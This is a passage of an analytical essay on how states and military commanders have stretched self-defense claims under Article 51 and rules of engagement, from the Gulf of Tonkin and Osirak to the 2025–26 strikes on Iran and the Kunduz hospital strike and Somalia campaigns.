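Hanyok's evidence points to carelessness in Washington, though one could also suspect that it manufactured the occasion. American interception sites had been told that the patrols were there to "stimulate and record" North Vietnamese reactions, but the reactions sought were radio and radar signals. Officials had never considered that Hanoi might connect the destroyer with the raids. McNamara had made the connection himself by the morning of 3 August, but the patrols continued, and raiding boats set out again on the nights of 3–4 and 4–5 August.

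If the president had based his request to Congress on the events of 2 August alone, he would have had to drop the word "repeatedly", and to be honest he would have had to drop "unprovoked" as well. The request might still have passed, because Congress was not inclined to refuse him. Attacks on American bases at Bien Hoa in November 1964 and Pleiku in February 1965 would also have given him other chances to ask. But the senators would have been voting on a small sea fight that followed American-backed raids, and Morse would have had an answer to his question.

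## Striking first: the 1981 reactor raid and the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

The American claim about 4 August 1964 failed because there had been no attack. Israel also claimed self-defense when its aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad in June 1981, but it cited a future threat rather than a recent attack. It argued that Iraq would one day be able to attack with nuclear weapons, and that by then it would be too late to stop Iraq. Israel and the United States made similar arguments about Iran in 2025 and 2026. The parties dispute some of the facts, but they mostly disagree about how early a state may strike and still call it defense.

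### The raid on Osirak

The raid began at 18:37 Baghdad time on Sunday 7 June. Its main target was Tamuz-1, a French-supplied 40-megawatt research reactor that most accounts call Osirak. Israel announced the raid the next day, and Iraq took the matter to the Security Council. At the first session, whose official record is the UN Security Council's *2280th Meeting* (1981), Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoon Hammadi, reported many civilian casualties and then spent much of his speech on Israel's own nuclear program.

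Israel claimed to have exercised its "inherent" right of self-defense, a claim a delegate quoted at a later session, according to the United Nations record. Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had never signed an armistice. Israel said that the reactor was for making bombs, that it would start up within weeks or months, and that bombing it after that could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. June 1981 was therefore the last time Israel could destroy the reactor without causing an intolerable number of deaths, even though an Iraqi bomb was still years away.

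Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), answered the factual part of this argument on 19 June. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), he described two ways Iraq could have misused the reactor. It could have removed the highly enriched fuel, but inspectors counted the fuel elements and had found none missing in January. France had delivered fuel containing about 12 kilograms of uranium. Iraq could also have surrounded the core with natural uranium to breed plutonium, perhaps eight kilograms a year, but an inspector would have seen the extra material. Israel had also spoken of a hidden laboratory 40 meters below the reactor, a figure it later corrected to four meters. Eklund replied that his inspectors knew the space well, that it housed the control rod machinery, and that nobody could have produced plutonium there.

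Israel's claim did not depend on the laboratory, however, and Eklund's evidence could not fully refute it. Inspections show what a government has done with its material so far, but Israel was worried about what Iraq would do later, when it might expel the inspectors or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The United States condemned the raid all the same. Its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, called Israel an important ally but said that it had not exhausted the diplomatic means open to it. She also quoted President Reagan's view that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". Britain's delegate said there had been no armed attack by Iraq and no instant or overwhelming necessity. Ireland's delegate accepted that Israel was entitled to worry about its security but, according to the Security Council's record, found it "deeply worrying" that Israel also claimed a right to act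 similarly in future.

These governments could reject Israel's claim without agreeing on whether the Charter ever permits a first strike, because Iraq had not attacked and was not about to. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) quotes the American position that there was no evidence that Iraq "had launched or was planning to launch an attack", and that the capacity to destroy another state does not by itself justify force against the state that has it.

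All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The resolution called the raid "premeditated", condemned it as a clear violation of the Charter, told Israel not to repeat it and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It imposed no sanctions. Kirkpatrick had warned that the United States would approve nothing "unfairly punitive".

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons program, and many people took this as proof that Israel had been right. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later argued from Iraqi sources that the program had been drifting before the raid, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret one. Israel could have been sincere in either case, even if it was mistaken about what the raid would achieve.

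### Three readings of Article 51

The strict reading starts from the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. The article mentions no other trigger, and on this reading an exception to the ban on force should not be wider than its words. A state that expects an attack may therefore mobilize, protest and go to the Security Council, but it may not strike first. Just Security reports that a significant number of states hold this view, and that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 countries, reaffirmed it in January 2024.

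Even strict readers of the law on self-defense rarely require a state to wait until it is hit. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein argued that an armed attack begins once the attacker has irrevocably committed itself, and that the United States could therefore lawfully have sunk the Japanese carriers on their way to Pearl Harbor. This reading allows force only against attacks already under way.

The wider reading relies instead on the word "inherent" in Article 51. A right can only be inherent if states had it before 1945. In the exchange over the Caroline, Britain and the United States had agreed that the right covered an attack about to happen. On this view the Charter left the older right intact, and the phrase about an armed attack describes the usual case rather than the only one. The United States and several of its allies take this position.

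The last step is the weakest. If the older right survived in full, the words "if an armed attack occurs" add nothing, and treaty drafters don't usually include conditions they don't mean. It is also debatable how far an exchange of letters between two governments a century earlier settled the law for everyone else. The practical argument for the wider reading is better. A government that knew enemy bombers would take off at dawn would not wait for them, and few other governments would blame it.

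The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has not chosen between these readings. In the Nicaragua case, it noted that neither party had raised the question of an imminent attack and expressed no view on it. The court left the question open again in 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, but added that Article 51 does not let a state use force outside the article's strict limits to protect "perceived security interests". That weakens the legal case for preventive force but leaves the lawfulness of anticipatory self-defense undecided.

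In 2004, a UN panel of sixteen former officials and diplomats tried to settle when a state may strike first. Secretary-General Kofi Annan had appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change after the invasion of Iraq. Its report, *A More Secure World*, says a threatened state may act alone if the attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the threat is real but not imminent, the state must take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force. The panel's example of a non-imminent threat was a hostile state acquiring the ability to make nuclear weapons, which is what Israel had argued Iraq was doing. If the Council refused, the panel reasoned, there would by definition still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment. The panel opposed letting individual states decide to use preventive force because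 "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

Strict readers objected that even this conceded too much. Governments at the UN's 2005 World Summit did not adopt the panel's position and declared only that the Charter was adequate as it stood. The panel had left "imminent" undefined, and the third reading relies on redefining it.

In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration had already proposed adapting the idea of an imminent threat to enemies who might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It defended acting first "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". The administration did not use this policy as its legal case for invading Iraq the following year. Just Security's article points out that the United States instead claimed that Iraq had breached a ceasefire resolution.

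Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, set out a more careful legal version of the idea in 2012. Under his principles, a government assessing whether an attack is imminent should consider how immediate and probable it is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be other opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. The government need not know where the attack will come or exactly what form it will take, but it needs a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups, which hide among civilians and do not mass troops on a border before they strike. The Obama administration adopted nearly the same list in 2016.

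Under the Caroline formula, an attack is imminent because of what the attacker is about to do. Bethlehem's list is a different test because it includes whether the defender will have other opportunities to stop the attack, so an attack can also count as imminent partly because those opportunities are running out. He meant this as one factor among several, but a government can rely mainly on it to argue that a state may strike at its last opportunity, however far off the attack may be.

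### Israel's letter of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began an air campaign against Iran. It hit nuclear sites, military bases and missile factories, and killed people involved in the nuclear program. Israel explained the campaign to the UN Security Council in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025). Foreign Minister Gideon Sa'ar wrote the explanation, and Ambassador Danny Danon forwarded it. Sa'ar wrote that Israel was acting to defend its security and very existence, but he did not cite Article 51.

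Sa'ar described the threat from Iran's nuclear and missile programs as "existential and imminent". He wrote that reliable intelligence had confirmed "in recent months" that Iran was speeding up secret work on a weapon, and that the operation followed a "critical development" in this work. He did not say what the development was, when Iran would have a weapon or when it meant to use one. The only timeline he gave for the threat concerned ordinary ballistic missiles. He said Iran planned to produce 10,000 of them within three years.

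He also wrote that Israel had acted in "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". This goes further than Bethlehem, whose window closes when a state can no longer effectively stop an attack. Sa'ar applied the idea to acquiring a weapon, even though a state that acquires a weapon may never use it.

The facts supporting the letter were much stronger than those in 1981. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, whereas Iraq had fired none before the Osirak raid. Eklund had found nothing wrong at Osirak, but on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The agency had also reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Sa'ar quoted Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had called Israel a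 tumor "that must be eradicated" less than a month before the strikes. An Israeli government could sincerely have feared Iran.

However, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran and the United States had a round of talks planned for 15 June. Iran's last direct attack on Israel was more than eight months old, and Israel had already answered it with strikes. Even if everything Sa'ar wrote about the nuclear program was true, he was describing what Iran might be able to do in the future.

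G7 leaders affirmed Israel's right to defend itself, while many Arab and Asian states condemned the strikes. Iran fired missiles at Israel in return and reported this to the Council as self-defense under Article 51 in *Letter dated 16 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2025). According to Sa'ar, the missiles had killed 24 civilians by 17 June.

### The American strikes of 22 June

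The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, on 22 June 2025. Its report to the Security Council, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (UN Security Council, 2025), cites Article 51. Dorothy Shea, the American chargé d'affaires, wrote that the strikes were meant to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop the threat of Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon". She gave no date for this threat and never used the word "imminent". She wrote instead that the threat had to be considered in light of more than four decades of Iranian hostility.

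Shea based the US claim mainly on collective self-defense of Israel, though she added that the United States was also protecting its own citizens and interests. A claim of collective self-defense is valid only if the state being helped has a valid claim of self-defense. If Israel was not defending itself against an armed attack when it struck on 13 June, the US strikes on 22 June were not collective self-defense.

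The White House's later summary of the year, the *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks*, called two very different actions self-defense. American forces had helped Israel shoot down Iranian missiles and drones in flight, which the White House described as "purely defensive in nature". Few would dispute that shooting down a missile headed for a city is self-defense. The White House justified bombing the three nuclear sites as collective self-defense and as advancing "vital U.S. interests", but did not call it purely defensive.

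Iran replied in *Letter dated 30 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2025). Its ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, relied on the strict reading, arguing that neither Israel nor the United States had suffered an armed attack, and cited Resolution 487 as a precedent. He overstated two points. He wrote that the ICJ had "consistently ruled" against force in anticipation of future threats, but the court has never decided whether force is lawful against an imminent one. He also wrote that the IAEA's latest report did not substantiate any breach of Iran's safeguards obligations, without mentioning that the agency's board had found Iran non-compliant less than three weeks earlier. He had a better answer to the American statement that "peaceful measures were exhausted", since the next round of talks was two days away when Israel attacked.

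Some American allies were also uneasy about whether the strikes were legal. President Emmanuel Macron of France said he shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but that the American strikes had no legal framework.

### The campaign of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time with much wider aims. The opening strikes killed Khamenei (D'Alessandra 2026). American objectives included destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy. A third round of indirect talks had just ended, and Oman, the mediator, expected technical discussions the following week.

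The Council met the same day. The United Nations' *Iran Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East* reports that the American delegate spoke of a "grave and mounting danger" from Iran's missiles and nuclear ambitions. A danger that is still growing fits preventive force better than anticipatory self-defense. Israel's delegate said the operation was necessary to protect Israeli civilians and complied with the Charter. China's delegate called it "shocking" that the strikes came during negotiations, and Colombia's warned against "selective interpretations" of self-defense. Several European delegates directed most of their criticism at Iran.

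Iran also claimed self-defense and promised to target only American bases in the region, not its neighbors. Bahrain, speaking for the Gulf states, rejected any attempt to justify the Iranian strikes that had already hit them. The Gulf states had not joined the attack on Iran, and Resolution 2817 condemned the strikes on them. A state that is the victim of an unlawful attack can also claim self-defense too broadly in choosing its targets.

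In a report to Congress on 2 March, the White House (2026) wrote that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons "despite the success" of the strikes of June 2025. The Council received the full legal claims in two letters dated 10 March. The United States wrote that it was defending Americans, American forces, Israel and other partners against "attacks and ongoing threats". It said that Iran had massively expanded its missile production since June 2025 to overwhelm the region's air defenses and shield the rebuilding of its nuclear program. It named no planned attack or date, and wrote that any analysis of imminence "must account for" decades of Iranian conduct, starting with the seizure of the American embassy in 1979.

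The United States also listed the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz among its purposes. Iran had threatened the strait before, but it disrupted shipping there as part of its response to the strikes of 28 February. The danger to shipping was real by 10 March, but it could not have prompted the attack.

Israel's letter was more specific about when Israel thought it had to act. According to *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026), Israel argued that without immediate action, Iran's nuclear and missile capabilities would soon reach a point where effective defense was no longer possible. The deadline was again the end of Israel's opportunity to act, and Israel gave no date more specific than "soon."

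Some officials in Washington did not think an attack was near. Just Security's article on the March letter quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio saying shortly before the war that Iran was "not enriching right now". It also quotes the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, who resigned on 17 March and wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Spain, and at first Britain, limited their military cooperation with the United States to avoid joining what they considered an illegal war. More than a hundred international law experts signed a letter calling the strikes a violation of the Charter, according to Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* collection.

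DAWN (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to the General Assembly, argued that the war did not qualify as self-defense even under the wider reading, because the United States had built up its forces for weeks while holding three rounds of talks. The build-up alone doesn't settle the question, since a government may reasonably prepare for an attack it fears. But the United States clearly had time to consider other means, and it was still using at least one of them, negotiation.

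### The argument from a continuing conflict

On 21 April 2026, about two weeks into a ceasefire, the US State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a much longer defense of the campaign, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). ThePrint reported that the department put it on its website without sending it to the media. Rubinstein wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". The March letter had included instructions to the Council on how to analyze imminence, but Rubinstein held that the analysis was unnecessary.

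He argued that Iran's earlier attacks had already created armed conflicts in which the United States and Israel could lawfully defend themselves. Iran and the groups it backed had attacked American forces well over a hundred times between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired directly at Israel in 2024. He took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) the standard that an armed conflict lasts until hostilities have stopped with some stability and permanence. In his view, the ceasefire of June 2025 did not meet that standard because both sides kept preparing to fight. He also argued that during a conflict a state need not show a new attack, or reassess necessity and proportionality, each time it uses force. He concluded that the strikes of 28 February had only resumed a lawful war.

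Israeli lawyers had made the same case for June 2025. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argued that Israel had not started a new war on 13 June and so did not have to meet the rules on starting one. Sa'ar had laid the basis for this argument in his letter, which referred to "this ongoing armed conflict" and described Iran as "substantially involved" in attacks by Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis. Under the Nicaragua judgment, substantial involvement in sending armed bands can also count as an armed attack.

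The argument makes sense while a war is still going on. Nobody expects a country under invasion to prove a new armed attack before each counterattack, or to stop fighting because the invader has paused to reload. A ceasefire that one side uses to rearm could be a similar pause. But it is unclear how long a pause can last before using force again becomes a new decision that needs its own justification.

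Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (2026) replies that Rubinstein mixed up two bodies of law. The law on the conduct of war determines when the Geneva Conventions protect prisoners and civilians, and lawyers deliberately set a very low threshold for applying it. According to the ICRC, capturing a single soldier can be enough to start an armed conflict. The law on the resort to force determines whether a state may fight at all. If the existence of an armed conflict removed the limits on resorting to force, the capture of one soldier could open the way to a full-scale war. The reply also cites Ukraine, which had been in an armed conflict with Russia since 2014, yet nobody infers that Russia needed no justification for invading in 2022.

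Rubinstein's main legal authority supports less than he claimed. He quoted a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, an earlier legal adviser, who said that a state need not reassess imminence before every action against an armed group once it has "lawfully resorted to force" against that group. Egan was discussing only armed groups and only imminence. He did not say that necessity and proportionality also lapse, and under the Obama administration's legal framework of the same year, both continue to apply when force affects another state's rights.

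The claim that the conflict was still going on eight months after the fighting stopped also contradicts the administration's earlier statements. Rubinstein wrote that the parties had made no unilateral declarations ending hostilities, but Trump announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and that October the State Department listed the war between Israel and Iran among eight that he had ended.

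Rubinstein did not give a start date for either conflict, which leaves open who attacked first. Both of Iran's barrages in 2024 followed Israeli attacks. The first came after a strike on Iranian officials at a diplomatic site in Damascus, and the second after attacks that killed a Hamas leader in Tehran and an Iranian general in Lebanon. Rubinstein also cited no Iranian attack on Israel or the United States between the end of the June war and 28 February.

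Israel could have made the same argument in 1981, because Iraq had never signed an armistice and still considered itself at war. Reagan mentioned this in Israel's favor, but the Council condemned the raid anyway. Thirty years earlier, Egypt had blocked ships bound for Israel from the Suez Canal, arguing that the two countries were still at war. The Council replied in Resolution 95 of 1951 that after almost two and a half years of armistice neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. The gap between the 2025 and 2026 strikes was shorter and followed a ceasefire rather than a signed armistice, so the resolution is not an exact precedent.

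Both governments had a fallback argument. Rubinstein argued that even if the law required a fresh assessment, the 2026 campaign would satisfy necessity and proportionality because a state may use enough force to end a series of attacks for good. In JUSTICE, the fallback for 2025 was that Israel had stopped once it judged the imminent nuclear threat neutralized "for the time being", and had agreed to a ceasefire. That is reasonable evidence of restraint in 2025, but it also suggests that Israel thought its defensive task was over for the moment, which makes it harder to treat the next campaign as part of the same act of defense.

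### How a planned attack can qualify without a lie

Suppose a government has spent months planning to destroy a rival's missile factories. The rival is hostile and arming but has not ordered an attack. Under the Caroline formula, the government can claim self-defense only by saying an attack is about to happen. That would be a false statement about the rival's plans, and investigators could in principle disprove it with intercepted messages and records of troop movements, the kind of evidence that exposed the error in the Gulf of Tonkin.

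If the test is the last window of opportunity, the government can truthfully say that the factories will be harder to destroy next year. This is true of almost any rival that is growing stronger. If the window closes when the rival acquires a weapon rather than when it prepares to use one, the government no longer has to say anything about a planned attack. If it may infer the rival's intentions from decades of conduct, it needs no current intelligence about them. And if it can say that an old conflict never ended, it does not have to make a prediction at all. (A similar choice would arise in an autonomous weapon, as a software setting for how far ahead a threat may lie.)

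None of these steps requires anyone to lie, so the planned attack goes ahead as self-defense with no false statements to expose. The steps also make it harder for the rival to avoid an attack. Under the Caroline formula, a state can remove the justification for striking it by standing its forces down. Iran can stop enriching uranium or limit its missiles, but neither would remove a justification based on the embassy seizure of 1979.

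The attacker also has some control over when a window closes. Just Security's article on the March letter cites reports that the timing of the February strikes depended on a chance to kill Khamenei. Such a chance may well be brief, but the last opportunity to carry out a particular attack is not the same as the last opportunity to prevent an Iranian one. The United States had also withdrawn in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's enrichment and let inspectors verify the limits. Iran then chose to enrich far beyond those limits and is responsible for doing so, but other means seemed to be running out in 2025 partly because Washington had abandoned one that was working.

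Israel and the United States may still have been sincere. Israel's fear of an Iranian bomb was almost certainly real in 2025. The case for pretext is stronger for the American campaign of 2026, because its stated purposes kept changing and because Trump called it a "performance" and compared it to the raid he had ordered on Venezuela in January. But a president who likes military spectacle may also believe that Iran is dangerous.

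### The case for not waiting

The best argument for striking early is that the Caroline formula depends on a state being able to defend itself at the last moment. A ship's crew that sees an attacker approaching can fire in time, but a country the size of Israel may have about ten minutes' warning of a ballistic missile from Iran. Its air defenses would have to stop every nuclear warhead, since one could kill a large part of its population. It would therefore need to act before launch. But attacking an enemy that already has nuclear weapons risks provoking their use, so force may be practical only before the weapons exist. Rubinstein wrote in a footnote that a right of self-defense that required waiting until a nuclear missile was ready to launch would be "futile".

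The High-level Panel wanted such cases taken to the Security Council. An Israeli government could reasonably doubt that this would help, because Russia or China could have vetoed any authorization to attack Iran, and public debate would have given Iran time to move its material. The panel's confidence that a non-imminent threat leaves time for other measures is also least convincing for a secret nuclear program, because the defender may not know how much time is left.

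However, the argument only works if the enemy would use the weapon despite the certainty of retaliation, and nuclear states have so far deterred one another, including some that hated each other. Any country with a nuclear-armed enemy could also make the same argument. Iraq could have made it in 1981 about Israel's nuclear weapons, which Hammadi described at length, and Iran could make it about them today. The argument also covers only weapons that could destroy a country in one blow. Israel survived hundreds of conventional missiles in 2024, so the case for attacking Iran's missile factories is much weaker, and the argument offers almost no justification for sinking its navy.

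Such a strike could be treated as unlawful but partly excusable, which would take the argument seriously without changing the rule. The Security Council came close to this in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel but did not punish it. A government certain that its survival was at stake could still strike and accept the condemnation, but the next government could not cite that attack as lawful. The drawback is that condemnation without a penalty may deter nobody.

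Rewriting the rule to permit the strike has a different drawback, because a state can then claim a new last chance to act every time its enemy repairs the damage. That is close to the continuing right that Ireland's delegate objected to in 1981. Israel acted in June 2025 in what Sa'ar called the last window, and less than nine months later it told the Council that time was running out again. Both statements can be true, because the first campaign set Iran's program back and Iran started to rebuild.

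## American self-defense strikes in Afghanistan and Somalia

American commanders in Afghanistan after 2014, and in Somalia for much of the past decade, worked under written rules, set in advance, that limited offensive strikes but exempted defensive ones. Officers close to the fighting decided which kind a strike was, whereas a government that calls its attack defensive has to persuade other governments, usually afterward. These two campaigns are the closest human precedents for an engagement cap with a defensive exemption, because such a cap would have the same structure.

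The American military uses the term "collective self-defense" to cover both helping defend another state and firing to protect partner forces on the ground, such as an Afghan commando unit or a Somali battalion.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and a wider "imminent"

The American standing rules of engagement give every unit commander an "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack on American forces or on people and property they have orders to protect. Directly impeding the forces' mission also counts. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against any of these. Commanders keep this right when a policy limits offensive operations, although they can tell their own troops to hold back.

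The scope of the right depends mostly on the word "imminent", which under these rules "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". In *When Looks Could Kill*, Erica Gaston (2017) studied how American, British, French and German forces applied such rules in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and observers. She cites an American military lawyer, Eric Montalvo, who traced the wording to a 2005 revision and linked it to the Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, which had loosened the meaning of "imminent" for states.

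The three European armies defined self-defense more narrowly than the American military did. It covered attacks that were under way or imminent, while firing on someone for showing hostile intent counted as offensive force and required authorization. Suppose a German and an American soldier both suspected a man on a phone near a convoy of reporting its position. Shooting him could count as self-defense for the American, but for the German it would be offensive force, if it was allowed at all.

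American troops could also act on threats that were some way off. One lawyer who had served in eastern Afghanistan described men carrying what looked like weapons across the border from Pakistan, with no American troops nearby. The lawyer said some commanders might treat this as the last or only opportunity to stop a clear threat, which is the same last-window argument that Israel made about Iran. A German commander gave the example of a known bomb maker working in a rural area, several days by road from the nearest soldiers. The commander said the Americans, unlike the Germans, would consider the bomb maker a lawful target.

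The wide definition led to terrible mistakes. A platoon commander saw four women gathering grass on a hilltop, mistook their sickles for weapons, and had them killed with an anti-tank missile. Marines shot a man who was crossing a river with a yellow jerry can, because bomb makers used such cans. These look like honest errors under a loose rule. But several of Gaston's interviewees also described a brief practice of "baiting" in Iraq, in which soldiers created a pretext to shoot by leaving out wire or other bomb-making material. They shot whoever came to pick it up, on the theory that picking it up showed hostile intent.

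There were also good reasons for a wide definition. The Taliban wore no uniforms and relied on buried bombs, so a soldier who waited for certainty might be killed before firing. A British soldier said that a narrow rule meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". American troops also got better at telling threats from ordinary life. For example, once they learned that Iraqi farmers dug at night to avoid the heat, fewer of them assumed that a man with a shovel was planting a bomb. When they had time, most called a commander or a lawyer before firing. Gaston's interviews establish that the American rules let troops act on weaker signs of a threat than their allies could, but not how often any army misjudged one. She acknowledges that much of her evidence on excessive force is anecdotal.

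From July 2009, NATO commanders tried to reduce civilian deaths by limiting air strikes in populated areas and some other kinds of force. Gaston thinks these limits may have made troops rely more on self-defense. That need not involve any dishonesty, since soldiers who lose one authority to use force will naturally judge a situation by the one they still have. She also observes that American forces extended self-defense from rifle fire to air strikes. A gunship or drone crew could fire in defense of any American or designated partner force within the large area the aircraft covered.

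### Kunduz, October 2015

NATO ended its combat mission in Afghanistan at the end of 2014 and replaced it with Resolute Support, a mission to train, advise and assist Afghan forces. Under its rules, American troops at Kunduz could not call in aircraft simply to help an Afghan unit take a building. They could defend themselves and Afghan units that headquarters had given a special protected status. On 2 October 2015, headquarters approved this status for several units around the city, provided that Americans were physically partnered with them.

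The Taliban had captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people, on 28 September. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in, and from 1 October they held the police chief's compound against repeated attacks. On the evening of 2 October, an Afghan unit told the Americans that it was about to raid an Afghan intelligence service compound 500 meters away, which it believed the Taliban held, and asked for air support while it cleared the compound. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), an American whose name is blacked out agreed "as long as the support was part of the overall defense of the forces". The Americans had therefore described their support for the raid as defense before it began and before anyone had shot at the raiders.

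An AC-130 gunship had taken off for Kunduz 69 minutes early, without the usual briefing, and one of its communications systems failed on the way. Over the city, the crew flew in a position that made their sensors less accurate in order to avoid a threat from the ground. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence compound, the sensors pointed at an empty field. They searched nearby and found a large compound about 300 meters away, which was a trauma hospital run by Doctors Without Borders (Médecins Sans Frontières, or MSF).

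The American ground commander could not see either compound. He spoke to the crew through an air controller and relied on the Afghans' descriptions, which were vague enough to fit the hospital. When the crew reported nine men in the compound, the controller immediately replied that the Taliban controlled it and the men were therefore hostile. Over the following minutes, he told the crew that the commander wanted to "lighten the load for partner forces", to "soften the target", and to destroy anything that might impede the partners' success. One of the crew said he was being very vague.

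About 25 minutes later the controller asked the crew to attack. They asked which rule of engagement authorized it, and he said it was collective self-defense. At 2:08 a.m. the gunship opened fire, and over the next half hour it fired 211 rounds into the main building and at people around it. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. Doctors Without Borders later reported 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

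The Afghan convoy that the strike was supposed to defend was about nine kilometers away, passing the airfield, and nobody was attacking it. The gunship's crew had been watching the convoy and knew where it was. In 68 minutes of observation, they had seen no hostile act or sign of hostile intent at the hospital or against the convoy. The investigators concluded that the commander had ordered "pre-assault fires", an attack on a position before friendly troops assault it, and that his authority did not cover this offensive use of force. They also doubted that the convoy had protected status, since no Americans were traveling with it.

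The ground commander, however, said he believed the convoy had halted at an intersection some 600 meters from its objective. He heard heavy gunfire from the west while the Afghans were urging him to strike. His men had been fighting for almost four days with little rest, and most of the recent attacks on them had come from the west. But tracking data put the convoy far from that intersection, and he could not have seen it from his position, though he claimed he had. The investigators called his account "internally inconsistent, implausible". He had also asked the crew to tell him when the convoy came within a kilometer of its objective. If he thought it had arrived, that would explain the timing of the strike, but it would fit a plan to bombard the building before the raid at least as well as a rescue.

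U.S. Forces-Afghanistan therefore found two separate failures. One was an honest mistake about the building. Neither the crew nor the troops on the ground knew they were attacking a hospital, although MSF had sent its location to American headquarters days earlier and the hospital was on the military's own list of protected sites. The other was the claim of self-defense, which would have been just as wrong if the gunship had hit the intended compound. The investigators wrote that the commander "willfully violated" the rules and had abused his authority to defend partner forces.

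General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, approved that finding. He also approved a finding that the tactical commander "was unsure of the authorities he was operating under" that night. The two are hard to reconcile, because a commander who does not know which rules apply to him may break them recklessly, but it is harder to say that he broke them willfully. According to the second finding, many commands had difficulty explaining the rules on force, and the earlier air strikes in Kunduz were among the most acute examples. The self-defense label was probably misused on other nights too, and some of that misuse probably came from confusion.

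The military's public explanation dealt mainly with the first failure. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reported that US Central Command blamed fatigue and the "fog of war", and said the commander and the crew both believed they were firing at an insurgent-held site about 400 meters from the hospital. The Pentagon also said the attack was not a war crime, because that label is usually reserved for intentional acts, according to Texas Public Radio (2016). These statements help explain why the gunship fired at a hospital, but not why anyone had permission to fire at the intelligence compound.

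The crew had asked the right question, but they accepted the name of the exemption as an answer. They did not ask who was under attack or where, even though they could see the convoy on their own sensors. If they had hit the intended building, the strike would most likely have been recorded as another act of collective self-defense.

### Somalia: the 2013 limits and the strike of March 2016

In Somalia, the limits came from President Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance of May 2013, which covered drone strikes and raids outside what it called areas of active hostilities. The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, and officials had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Lethal force was allowed only if capture was infeasible, the local government was unable or unwilling to deal with the threat, and there was no reasonable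 alternative. Officials in Washington reviewed proposed strikes before anyone could carry them out.

The main enemy in Somalia was al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group whose leader had sworn allegiance to al-Qaeda in 2012. American lawyers did not at first regard the whole group as a lawful target. The domestic legal basis for strikes was the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, and the administration applied it only to members of al-Shabaab whom it considered part of al-Qaeda. It killed the group's leader, Ahmed Abdi Godane, on that basis in 2014.

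Just Security's *Still at War* explains that strikes in collective self-defense of partner forces did not go through the normal vetting or require a prior determination that the 2001 law covered the targets. Even if the United States could not target an ordinary al-Shabaab fighter for belonging to the group, it could target him if he threatened an African Union or Somali unit working with American forces.

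On 5 March 2016 American aircraft struck an al-Shabaab training camp and killed an estimated 150 fighters. The United States called this self-defense against an imminent attack on partner forces. Gaston notes that the rules of engagement allowed Americans to defend the African Union troops in Somalia. The claim may have been true. A large group of fighters about to leave for an attack is a real danger, and their camp may be the best place to stop them. But striking a camp is very different from returning fire, and calling it self-defense relies on the reading of "imminent" that does not require an attack to be immediate. Outsiders also could not check the intelligence about what the fighters would do next.

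Later in 2016 the administration decided that al-Shabaab as a whole was an "associated force" of al-Qaeda, which brought all its members under the 2001 law. Brian Finucane and Stephen Pomper, who had both worked in the Obama administration, wrote that the decision followed press reports that American forces had been ordering strikes on a range of al-Shabaab fighters in collective self-defense for more than a year. If they are right, American forces used the self-defense exemption to carry out a campaign against the group before the government had decided whether it could wage one.

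### Three changes to the rules

In early 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which put looser wartime targeting rules into effect there. Later that year he replaced Obama's guidance with rules that let commanders approve strikes on a wider range of targets. The new rules still required near certainty that civilians would not be harmed. The number of strikes more than doubled in his first year. Just Security, using a tally by the think tank New America, reports 61 strikes in 2019 and 49 in 2020.

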